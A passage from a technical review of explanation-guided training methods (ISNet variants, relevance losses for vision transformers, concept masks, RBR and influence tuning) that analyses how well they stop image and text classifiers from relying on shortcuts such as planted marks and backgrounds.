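With the object and the mark both at 1, $A$ wins by 2 to 1. Without the mark, $B$ wins by 3 to 0. The logits always add up to $v$, which doesn't depend on the mark, so the LRP-ε heatmap gives the mark no relevance. The LRP-z⁺ heatmap gives it none either, because the mark can only lower $u$. The Dual ISNets in the tests with planted marks evidently didn't use the marks this way, since their scores stayed the same when the marks changed.

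The Selective ISNet uses a single heatmap per image and explains a quantity that depends on every logit:

$$\eta_c=\ln\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}=z_c-\ln\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{z_{c'}}.$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $P_c$ is its softmax probability. The last term is a smooth version of the largest logit among the other classes, so $\eta_c$ is roughly the difference between $z_c$ and that logit. A mark that only lowers the other classes' logits raises $\eta_c$ and therefore appears in the heatmap.

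Bassi and colleagues choose the class with the lowest logit as $c$. When $P_c$ is 0.5, $\eta_c$ is zero and the heatmap tends to be faint. Early in training, the most likely class often has a probability near 0.5, but the least likely class rarely does. With 120 equally likely classes, for example, $\eta_c$ is −4.8. However, every other class affects $\eta_c$ in proportion to its probability. Once the network is confident, the heatmap therefore mostly compares the least likely class with the most likely one, and a mark that affects only the classes in between will hardly show up.

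The Stochastic ISNet explains one ordinary logit per image, chosen at random. The highest logit has a 50% chance of selection, and the others share the remaining 50% equally. Choosing uniformly would neglect marks that raise the winning logit. Each dog breed has about 80 training images, so with 120 classes, uniform sampling would explain the winning logit for fewer than one image per breed in each pass through the data. The 50% rule raises this to about 40 images. But each losing logit is chosen for only 0.4% of images, so the method depends on many passes to cover all the logits.

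### LRP-Flex and intermediate heatmaps

The original ISNet software needed separate code for each network architecture, and with the additions for the Dual variant and for ResNets, a common family of image networks, it grew to about 4,000 lines. Bassi and colleagues also offer a replacement about a tenth as long, LRP-Flex, which uses the close relation between LRP-ε and the gradient. It has four steps:

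1. Change the backward rule of every ReLU, so that a unit with activation $a$ multiplies the signal by $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ instead of by 1 or 0.
2. Run the network forward and store the output of each ReLU.
3. Ask the software for the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the input. Because of the changed rule, the result is not the true gradient.
4. Multiply the result by the input, pixel by pixel, to obtain the LRP-ε heatmap.

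The software must switch off the changed rule when it computes the weight updates. Apart from this requirement, the method works for any network whose hidden layers have no nonlinearity except ReLU. It can't produce LRP-z⁺ heatmaps, so the Dual ISNet still needs the longer code.

For the Selective ISNet, step 3 starts from $\ln(P_c+\mu)-\ln(1-P_c+\mu)$ with $\mu=0.01$, because $\eta_c$ is unbounded as $P_c$ approaches 0 or 1. Adding $\mu$ also weakens the heatmap for a class with a probability near 0. At a probability of 0.0001, a change in the class's logit changes this expression only about 1% as much as it changes $\eta_c$. The background term of the ISNet loss compensates by dividing by the relevance on the object, but the foreground term, which keeps the total relevance on the object within a preset range, has no such correction.

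That range depends on the network and the type of heatmap, so Bassi and colleagues set it by briefly training an ordinary classifier and measuring the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of the total absolute relevance in its heatmaps. The range runs from $M-3S$ to $M+3S$, but they keep the lower end above $M/5$ and the upper end below 25 times the lower end. They also let the foreground term grow linearly instead of quadratically when relevance is far too high, which makes early training more stable.

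A further addition, LRP Deep Supervision, applies the heatmap loss inside the network as well as at the input. LRP produces a heatmap at every layer as it works back to the input, so the software can shrink the mask to each layer's size and penalize relevance outside it. In a ResNet, Bassi and colleagues apply the loss at the input, at the start of each of the four main stages and just before the final pooling layer. They expect the later part of a network to be easier to correct than the whole. Like a penalty on Grad-CAM, a penalty on late layers alone can miss background information that has moved into positions over the object, but the penalty at the input guards against this.

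### Digits, dog breeds and X-rays

Bassi and colleagues tested the variants on three tasks. In the digit task, a white pixel in the top row indicated the class. In the dog task, a white number from 0 to 119 in the top left corner indicated the breed. The third task was the earlier COVID-19 experiment, with X-rays from other hospitals as the test set. They trained a ResNet18, a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121, all from random weights.

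Each cell in the first two columns gives three scores, first with the planted mark as in training, then without it, then with a misleading mark. The scores are accuracy in percent for digits, ROC AUC averaged over pairs of breeds for dogs, and F1 out of 100 for X-rays.

| Training | Digits | Dogs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 / 65.4 / 12.4 | 1 / 0.547 / 0.454 | 54.6 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 97.0 / 96.7 / 96.7 | 0.941 / 0.569 / 0.465 | 55.0 |
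| ISNet loss on gradient × input | 94.9 / 94.9 / 94.9 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 32.3 |
| Background erased | not tested | 0.896 / 0.897 / 0.897 | 64.5 |
| Original ISNet | 98.5 / 98.5 / 98.5 | not tested | 77.3 |
| Dual ISNet | 97.9 / 97.9 / 97.9 | 0.905 / 0.905 / 0.905 | 71.5 |
| Selective ISNet | 96.7 / 96.7 / 96.7 | 0.799 / 0.798 / 0.799 | 77.0 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 98.3 / 98.3 / 98.3 | 0.859 / 0.857 / 0.857 | 73.1 |

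The penalties perform almost equally well on the digits. The mark is a single pixel, the network is fairly shallow, and even RRR loses only 0.3 points when the mark is removed. A reference network trained without the mark scored 98.5%, the same as the original ISNet.

On the dog images, RRR failed almost as badly as training without a penalty. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to the loophole in RRR's loss, since the network shrank all its input gradients instead of moving them onto the dog. The three ISNet variants did not rely on the number, but their scores differed. Deep supervision removed most of this difference by raising the Selective ISNet to 0.900 and the Stochastic ISNet to 0.885. The Dual ISNet's score changed little, reaching 0.895.

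The reference network for the dogs, trained and tested without numbers, reached an AUC of 0.809. The Dual ISNet and the pipeline that erases the background both beat it by about 0.09. Removing the planted numbers can't explain this lead, because the reference network never saw any. Natural backgrounds were probably a distraction too, in a task with few images per breed. AUC measures how well a network separates two breeds at a time, so a network can score 0.905 and still often fail to pick the right breed out of 120.

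GAIN, the Grad-CAM method, relied on planted shapes in the earlier dog experiment, but here it did not rely on the numbers and scored about 0.80 on all three tests. Grad-CAM penalties therefore do not always fail, and Bassi and colleagues say that the data, the network and the course of training can all affect whether they do.

The AUC of 0.55 for gradient times input means that the network learned almost nothing about dogs. This version lacks the ε of the Selective ISNet, since LRP without ε is the gradient times the input, but it also explains the softmax probability of the winning class instead of $\eta_c$ for the lowest one. That second difference could also explain the failure, because the gradient of a probability approaches zero as the network becomes confident, whatever the value of ε. However, Bassi and colleagues report that explaining every logit gave similar results in preliminary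 tests. The failure is also consistent with the earlier one on DenseNet121, which is better evidence that ε helps in deep networks because the explained quantity there was the same with and without ε.

On the X-rays, the Selective ISNet performed comparably to the original ISNet, but the Dual and Stochastic ISNets scored 5.8 and 4.2 points lower, with margins of error of about 0.9. Bassi and colleagues nonetheless describe all three variants as comparable to the original. All three still beat the pipeline that erases the background. The ranking was reversed on the dog task without deep supervision, where the Dual ISNet was best and the Selective ISNet worst, so neither is the obvious choice for a new task.

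The method's inventors ran all these tests and also tuned the competing methods. They report no margins of error for the digit and dog tests, and their margins for the X-ray tests again leave out variation between training runs.

### How much time the variants save

Bassi and colleagues timed one pass through 13,932 images on an NVIDIA RTX 3080 graphics card. An ordinary DenseNet121 took half a minute, the Selective and Stochastic ISNets 5 minutes each, and the Dual ISNet 13 minutes. Deep supervision roughly doubled the ISNets' times, to between 9 and 26 minutes. None of these times depends on the number of classes.

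Training for 200 passes takes about 16 hours with the Selective or Stochastic ISNet. The original ISNet takes 26 hours for 2 classes, 100 hours for 10 and about 440 days for 1,000, and it is faster than the Dual ISNet only for up to about three classes. For 120 dog breeds, training time fell from an estimated two months to about one day. The fastest variant still takes ten times as long to train as a classifier without a penalty.

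### Relevance losses for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a text. Attention heads pass information between the patches and a class token, an extra position from which the network makes its prediction. LRP-Flex doesn't cover these networks because their attention heads use softmax, a nonlinearity other than ReLU. Training them from scratch also takes a lot of computation, so Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) correct an already trained network with a short round of further training (fine-tuning) in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*.

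Their relevance map is not LRP but a combination of attention and gradients. For each layer, they multiply the attention weights $A$ by the gradient of the chosen logit $s$ with respect to those weights, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar A=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A}\odot A\Big)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R.$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so each position is initially relevant only to itself, and the update on the right adds the effect of each layer. The class token's row in the final matrix gives the relevance of every patch. Since this map contains a gradient, a loss on it requires double backpropagation. The map also drops negative evidence and covers one class at a time, so it can miss a background that affects the prediction by lowering the other logits. The ISNet needs its extra heatmaps for this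 case.

The loss has three terms:

$$L=0.8\,\big(2L_{\text{bg}}+0.3L_{\text{fg}}\big)+0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The background term $L_{\text{bg}}$ is the mean squared relevance outside the object. The foreground term $L_{\text{fg}}$ is the mean squared distance between the relevance inside the object and 1, the highest possible relevance. The foreground term has a small weight so that the network can rely more on some parts of an object than others. The classification term $L_{\text{cls}}$ is cross-entropy with the class the network already predicts in place of the true label, so fine-tuning needs no labels. This term makes the network more confident in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

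The fine-tuning set had only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and another 414 images were used for validation. The masks came from people or from TokenCut, a program that finds objects without training on human masks. Chefer and colleagues used the same loss weights for all seven transformers they tested and adjusted only the learning rate.

They then tested the networks on collections that differ from ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and ObjectNet contains household scenes with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain artworks and drawings. The table lists accuracy in percent for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, and includes results for versions of the loss with one part changed.

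| Fine-tuning of ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 35.8 |
| Full loss, human masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 36.3 | 36.2 |
| Full loss, TokenCut masks | 80.4 | 23.0 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| No background term | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
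| No foreground term | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| No classification term | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| True labels in classification term | 81.7 | 21.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 35.8 |

Across the seven networks, human masks raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, but lowered it by 0.8 points on ImageNet. TokenCut masks did equally well on average. The gains were smaller for artworks (2.7 points) and drawings (0.9 points), which would fit with the loss reducing reliance on backgrounds, since such pictures often have none. On these shifted collections, classes absent from the fine-tuning images improved about as much as those present, although individual classes varied widely.

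The altered versions complicate this account. Without the background term, ViT-B still gained 4.6 points on ObjectNet, compared with 7.1 with it. Chefer and colleagues don't report results for fine-tuning with the classification term alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from making the network more confident. Removing the classification term lowered ViT-B's score on ImageNet-A by 6.2 points, but a second transformer, DeiT-B, did slightly better on ObjectNet without it.

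The lead over RRR is similarly complicated, because their version of RRR used true labels while their loss used the network's predictions. When both use true labels, the lead on ImageNet-A falls from 5.2 points to 2.6. RRR was also harder to tune, and they had to search for its settings separately for each network. They cite evidence that input gradients are a less reliable explanation for transformers than for convolutional networks.

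None of these datasets has a planted shortcut, so the tests measure accuracy on unfamiliar images but don't directly measure how much the networks rely on backgrounds. Dembinsky and colleagues did plant shortcuts, and found that training on masked images worked better than constraining attributions, including for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The transformer was more robust to begin with, so both approaches had less to correct. They chose each penalty weight by its accuracy on the randomized test set, which favors the penalties, but they constrained input gradients rather than relevance maps of the kind Chefer and colleagues use.

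### Masks made of concepts

A mask over the whole object treats all its parts as equally useful. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) builds on the same software but uses masks of particular concepts, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A language model generates concepts for each class, and the segmentation program Grounded-SAM searches the training images for them. The method drops concepts found in too few images and builds the mask from the rest. This produced 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes without human annotation.

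The relevance map comes from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. Let $\Phi_p$ be the relevance of patch $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss averages $-\ln\Phi_p$ over the concept patches and $-\ln(1-\Phi_p)$ over all other patches. These terms penalize extreme errors more heavily than squared distances do. The classification term and the number of images are the same as those Chefer and colleagues used.

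Elisha and colleagues compared the concept masks with masks of the whole object under the same loss. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 24.1% with object masks and to 26.1% with concept masks. On ObjectNet, it rose from 35.1% to 41.7% with object masks and to 42.3% with concept masks. Most of the improvement therefore came from separating the object from the background. The concepts had a clearer benefit on ImageNet itself, where accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.3% with object masks but rose to 82.6% with concept masks.

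Their figures for the same network vary between experiments. For ViT-B with concept masks, accuracy ranges from 24.1% to 27.8% on ImageNet-A and from 36.3% to 48.5% on ImageNet-R. A two-point advantage for concepts on ImageNet-A is smaller than the 3.7-point spread there, so it needs confirmation.

AttnLRP gave better results than the other explanations tested. With the rest of the method unchanged, ViT-B scored 27.8% on ImageNet-A with AttnLRP and 25.9% with Grad-CAM. On ImageNet-R, the scores were 48.5% and 43.3%. Two gradient-based methods scored in between on both datasets, the better one within a point of AttnLRP. A method that uses explanations to alter the training images, instead of penalizing the explanations, also came close. On a synthetic test that rotates objects, it scored 50.7%, compared with 52.2% for the concept masks, 44.8% for RRR and 40.3% without fine-tuning.

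Automatic concepts can also reintroduce a shortcut. Elisha and colleagues mention water as useful context for recognizing a duck, and a branch for a lorikeet. But if the aim is to classify birds by anatomy, water is the shortcut in the waterbird example. A mask that includes water would reward the network for using it, and the person training the network would notice this only by inspecting the list of concepts.

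### Relevance as a weight on features

*Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) uses LRP during training without masks or a penalty. In few-shot classification, a network must recognize new classes from a few labeled examples of each, here one or five. This is harder when the new classes are of a different kind from those in training, such as bird species after training on everyday objects.

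For each training task, the network first makes an ordinary prediction. LRP then assigns relevance to the features that enter the final classifier, and the software scales these scores to lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying each feature by one plus its relevance $R$ can double it or reduce it to zero. The classifier makes a second prediction from the reweighted features $f\odot(1+R)$, and the loss is

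$$L=\xi\,\ell(y,p)+\lambda\,\ell(y,p_{\text{LRP}}),$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $y$ the correct label, $p$ the first prediction and $p_{\text{LRP}}$ the second. If the network favors a wrong class, the reweighting amplifies the features responsible, and the second term penalizes them more strongly. Sun and colleagues argue that this stops the network from specializing in a few features of the training classes.

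They trained three kinds of network on everyday objects and tested them on birds, cars, places and plants. With five examples per class, the accuracy of the best-suited network, which compares images by cross attention, rose from 63.1% to 66.6% on birds and from 50.5% to 53.3% on plants. A second network, RelationNet, gained less than one percentage point in all four domains with five examples per class, and its accuracy on places fell slightly with one.

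The method can't replace a mask when a shortcut is present. A shortcut that leads to the correct training label receives positive relevance, so the reweighting amplifies it, and no term in the loss penalizes its use.

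## Influence functions as a training constraint

The penalties so far use explanations that take the network's weights as given. An influence function relates those weights to the training data that produced them. It estimates how the trained model would change if one training example counted for more, or if some of that example's pixels had different values. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) turns this estimate into an explanation penalty, RBR, which acts on marked pixels as the gradient penalty (RRR) does. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) constrains which training examples a prediction draws on and places no constraint on the input features. Both methods simplify the influence function heavily, so we describe the original first.

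### From a training example to a test prediction

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Suppose that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta),$$

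where $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ is an input with its label. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss of one example $z$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)=0$, and therefore

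$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $H=\nabla^2_\theta R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its inverse determines how far a push on the weights moves them. A single example can move the weights a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but barely at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the formula estimates the effect of removal without retraining.

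Changing the pixels of $z$ by a small amount $\delta$ is equivalent to removing $z$ and adding an altered copy. The shift in the weights then depends on the difference between the two gradients, which is approximately $[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L]\,\delta$. This matrix of mixed derivatives has one row per weight and one column per pixel. To find out what the shift does to a test example, Koh and Liang multiply it by the gradient of that example's loss:

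$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The result has one number for each pixel of the training example. A positive number means that raising that pixel's value during training would have raised the loss on the test example.

In one case study, Koh and Liang used the formula to find a shortcut in a logistic regression trained on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the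 training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, and the formula for changed inputs showed that the child feature contributed substantially.

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. A deep network generally violates these assumptions, most obviously in the middle of training. Forming and inverting the Hessian $H$ also takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for a network with $p$ weights. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and a vector through repeated products with $H$, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. This is practical for inspecting a finished model, but a penalty would have to repeat the approximation as the weights change and also differentiate through it.

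### The part that RBR keeps

RBR keeps only the last of the formula's three factors. Shao and colleagues drop the gradient of the test loss because the test set is not available during training. They replace the inverse Hessian by the identity matrix because they are mainly interested in which changes to an example would alter the model most. To get one score per pixel, they sum the mixed derivatives over all the weights:

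$$M_d=\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_d\,\partial\theta_i}.$$

They then multiply this by $G_d=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k$, the input gradient that RRR penalizes. With the mask $A$, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{RBR}}=\frac1N\sum_n\sum_k-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\big(A_{nd}\,M_{nd}\,G_{nd}\big)^2+\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

Their argument for the product is based on plots from two small networks trained on two-dimensional data. The input gradients looked noisy across the whole plane, while the product was concentrated along the boundary between the classes.

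One step of gradient descent on an example changes the weights in proportion to $-\nabla_\theta L$, and $M_d$ measures how the sum of those changes depends on pixel $d$. $M_d$ therefore describes the next training step, whereas an influence function describes the model at the end of training.

The missing inverse Hessian matters because influence estimates can have the wrong sign without it. Koh and Liang computed influences with and without it for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. In the full calculation, many of the 7s were harmful.

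The sum over weights loses information too. It is equivalent, up to sign, to replacing the gradient of the test loss with a vector of ones, and an equal change in every weight has no special relevance to a prediction. In a softmax classifier, the last layer contributes nothing to $M_d$. If that layer receives activations $h_j$, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight from $h_j$ to class $k$ is $(\hat y_k-y_k)h_j$. The predicted probabilities and the labels each add up to 1 over the classes, so these derivatives add up to zero for every $j$. A softmax classifier without hidden layers would therefore have an RBR penalty of zero however much it relied on the shortcut.

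### RBR with a single weight

The smallest useful example has one input $x$, one weight $w$ and one logit, $wx$. The probability of the correct class is $p=1/(1+e^{-wx})$ and the loss is $-\ln p$. Differentiating the loss with respect to $w$ gives $-(1-p)x$. Differentiating that with respect to $x$ gives the mixed derivative, and the input gradient follows from $\ln p+\ln(1-p)$:

$$M=-(1-p)(1-pwx),\qquad G=(1-2p)\,w.$$

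If the training set consists of copies of this example, the Hessian is $p(1-p)x^2$. The table shows the results for $x=1$.

| $w$ | $p$ | $M$ | $H^{-1}M$ | RBR penalty, $(MG)^2$ | Gradient penalty, $G^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.26 | −1.11 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 1.28 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.088 | 1.95 | 0.057 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.027 | 3.99 | 0.017 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0004 | 9.00 | 0.00002 | 100 |

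The gradient penalty rises steadily with the weight, as it should if $x$ is a shortcut. The RBR penalty drops to zero near $w=1.28$, where $M$ changes sign, even though $x$ is the model's only input. It peaks near $w=3.1$. Beyond that, increasing the weight lowers both the cross-entropy and the penalty, so only weight decay discourages reliance on the shortcut.

The fading comes from the factor $1-p$. In a deep network, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights also tends to vanish as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches 1, and the mixed derivative usually vanishes with it. Ross and colleagues used log probabilities in RRR to avoid this kind of fading, and multiplying by $M$ brings it back. The inverse Hessian would have compensated for the fading in this example, since $H^{-1}M$ keeps growing with the weight.

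RBR should therefore work best early in training, before the network is confident. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), RBR failed to correct networks that had already learned a planted shortcut. This is consistent with the prediction, although Friedrich and colleagues suspect that poor tuning of the loss caused the failure.

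The product form also makes the RBR penalty zero whenever the input gradient is zero. When a hidden unit is off at the training example, RBR therefore misses it, just as RRR does. But a network can have zero RBR penalty and still have a large gradient inside the mask, as the second row of the table shows.

### Why training needs third derivatives

The penalty contains $M_d$, which is already a second derivative of the loss. To lower the penalty, training must differentiate it with respect to the weights, and this produces terms of the form

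$$\frac{\partial M_d}{\partial\theta_j}=\sum_i\frac{\partial^3L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_d\,\partial\theta_i}.$$

Software can compute $M_d$ without storing all these derivatives separately. It runs a backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the weights and sums the entries. It then differentiates the sum with respect to the pixels, which gives $M_d$ for the whole image at once. Finally, it differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. The three rounds of differentiation are nested, and RRR needs only two.

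Shao and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, in their small networks, so all these derivatives exist. They also applied RBR to VGG-16, a 16-layer image network with ReLUs. The penalty still partly works there because the softmax and the multiplication of weights in successive layers have nonzero higher derivatives. But the software treats the second derivative of every ReLU as zero, so the penalty ignores how changing a pixel or weight might switch units on or off.

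Higher derivatives also make the size of the penalty unpredictable. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda$ ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^8$ for RBR, compared with $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$ for RRR. On digits alone, the RBR value was $10^8$ in one experiment and $10^{-3}$ in another with a smaller network and a different mask. Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the RBR loss to keep gradients from exploding. A user without a trustworthy validation set would have trouble finding a suitable $\lambda$ across such a wide range.

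### A mask whose signs cancel

Shao and colleagues allow three values in the mask. They say that a 1 discourages the network from using a feature, a −1 encourages it, and a 0 has no effect. But the printed formula squares the mask along with the scores. Since $(-1)^2=1^2$, the loss penalizes features marked −1 as much as those marked 1.

This makes no difference in their toy color experiment, where the mask contained only 0s and 1s. It could matter a great deal for their photographs, whose masks had 1s on the irrelevant region and −1s everywhere else. Under the printed formula, the penalty would cover every pixel equally and the annotation would have no effect.

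Moving the mask outside the square, as $A_{nd}(M_{nd}G_{nd})^2$, would restore the intended signs, but the loss could then fall without bound as scores grew in the encouraged region, unless something else limited the scores. Friedrich and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original paper, later restated the RBR loss with a mask of only 0s and 1s. That version is consistent and purely a penalty, but it leaves unclear which formula produced the results on photographs.

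### Rules, convergence and robustness

The first tests used the 5 × 5 color images that Ross and colleagues designed, in which the corner pixels and the top row each reveal the class. Shao and colleagues penalized one rule at a time in a network with 30 hidden units. On 25 randomly selected test images, the most important pixels under RBR moved to the other rule. Under RRR they sometimes covered only part of the other rule or missed it. Shao and colleagues judged each network by the explanation its training had optimized, so this comparison gives little independent evidence about what the networks used.

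Test accuracy is more informative. Shao and colleagues trained small networks on DecoyMNIST and on a version of the color images with an added patch whose color gave away the label. Without a penalty, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on the test images. RBR raised test accuracy and needed fewer passes through the data than RRR.

This comparison used one penalty weight per method and dataset. On DecoyMNIST, $\lambda$ was 0.001 for RBR and 10 for RRR. Both values followed the usual advice to match the size of the penalty to that of the cross-entropy, but a stronger RRR penalty or another learning rate might have closed the gap. Each run on DecoyMNIST took 9 minutes with RBR and 7 with RRR. This overhead was higher in later measurements on other networks.

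Shao and colleagues also tested whether RBR protects a network against adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. They set the mask to all ones, so it carried no information about a shortcut, and trained networks with six hidden layers on the color images and on ordinary MNIST. As the changes grew larger, the RBR network's accuracy dropped only slightly, while that of the RRR and unpenalized networks dropped sharply.

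However, the attack favored RBR. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Shao and colleagues replaced the gradient in this method with the influence score, which is part of the quantity that RBR suppresses. If training has reduced that score to noise, its sign gives the attack little useful direction.

An attack based on the influence score can even move the input in the wrong direction. In the one-weight model, reducing $x$ always raises the loss when $w$ is positive. But $M$ is positive once $wx$ exceeds 1.28, so for a confident prediction the attack increases $x$ and lowers the loss. The attack clearly harmed the other networks in the experiment, but this doesn't show whether RBR would withstand an attack based on the true gradient.

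### Horses, dogs and diseased leaves

The most demanding tests used photographs and a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues took the horse and dog images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Many horse pictures have a line of text in the bottom left corner naming the source, and the unpenalized network often relied on it. That network reached 99% accuracy on the training images and 87% on the test images, where guessing would score 50%. The second dataset contained images of leaf tissue on a nutrient solution, some healthy and some infected with the fungus *Cercospora*. For these images, the network often relied on the background.

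Shao and colleagues marked the source tags and the plant backgrounds as irrelevant. They then tested each network on two altered versions of the test images, one with the marked region randomized and one with everything else randomized. A network that relied on the object should still do well on the first version but do badly on the second.

| Test images | No penalty | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
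| VOC, marked region randomized (high is good) | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| VOC, the rest randomized (low is good) | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Plants, marked region randomized (high is good) | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Plants, the rest randomized (low is good) | 70 | 54 | 51 |

On the horses and dogs, RBR passed only half of this test. It gave the highest accuracy, 84%, when the source tags were unusable. But when only the tags were usable, the RBR network still classified 76% of the images correctly, slightly more than the unpenalized network. It had apparently learned more about the animals without ceasing to use the tags. Shao and colleagues count the result as a success because the network was more accurate without the tags than with the tags alone. By the same comparison RRR did better, with 81% against 65%, and only RRR lowered accuracy on the tags alone relative to the unpenalized network.

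The result for the plants is more favorable. With only the background intact, the RBR network performed close to chance, and its accuracy on the leaves, with the background randomized, rose from 50% to 62%. RRR also removed most of the reliance on the background but raised accuracy on the leaves by only four points. RBR's 62% is still well below the 82% that the unpenalized network scored on unaltered images. Some of that gap may arise because the random backgrounds are unlike anything in the training data.

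The two datasets also provide weak and conflicting evidence about the mask. A penalty spread evenly over the image could explain why accuracy on the horses and dogs rose in both tests, but it would not readily explain why the plant network came to rely less on the background and more on the leaf.

The figures in the table have no margins of error, and Shao and colleagues do not report how the penalized networks performed on the unaltered test images. Repeated runs and a control that applied the same penalty to every pixel would make the experiment more convincing.

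### Influence tuning

Some shortcuts do not occupy particular pixels or words, so a mask cannot mark them. For example, a text classifier might rely on the length of a document or the order of its words. Han and Tsvetkov's approach works without a mask, as long as we know which examples share the shortcut.

Suppose a network is trained to classify sentences as long or short, and most long sentences in the training data begin with "Positive." and most short ones with "Negative." When the network classifies a long sentence that begins with "Positive.", all the long training sentences should help equally, whatever their first word. If those that also begin with "Positive." help more, the network is using the first word to judge length.

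To measure this, Han and Tsvetkov replace the influence function with the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\frac{g\cdot g'}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\quad g'=\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta).$$

If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. The cosine between the gradients contains no inverse Hessian. It also ignores their length, which keeps a few unusual examples with very large gradients from appearing influential for every prediction.

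For each update, the method picks a probe $z'$ from the training set and two small groups of $k$ training examples with the same label. The examples $A_1,\dots,A_k$ share the probe's shortcut value, and the examples $B_1,\dots,B_k$ have a different one. The influence loss is the squared difference between the groups' average influences:

$$J=\big(\bar{\mathcal I}_A-\bar{\mathcal I}_B\big)^2,\qquad \bar{\mathcal I}_A=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal I(A_i,z'),$$

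with $\bar{\mathcal I}_B$ defined in the same way. Its gradient is $2(\bar{\mathcal I}_A-\bar{\mathcal I}_B)(\nabla_\theta\bar{\mathcal I}_A-\nabla_\theta\bar{\mathcal I}_B)$. If group $A$ has more influence, a step down this gradient reduces the influence of $A$ and raises that of $B$ until they match.

The gradient of the cosine itself requires second derivatives. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1, $c$ their cosine, and $H_z$ and $H_{z'}$ the Hessians of the two examples' losses. The four terms that Han and Tsvetkov derive can then be collected into two:

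$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal I=\frac{H_z\,(u'-c\,u)}{\|g\|}+\frac{H_{z'}\,(u-c\,u')}{\|g'\|}.$$

Each term is a Hessian-vector product, which software can compute without forming the Hessian. The method thus needs one fewer order of differentiation than RBR.

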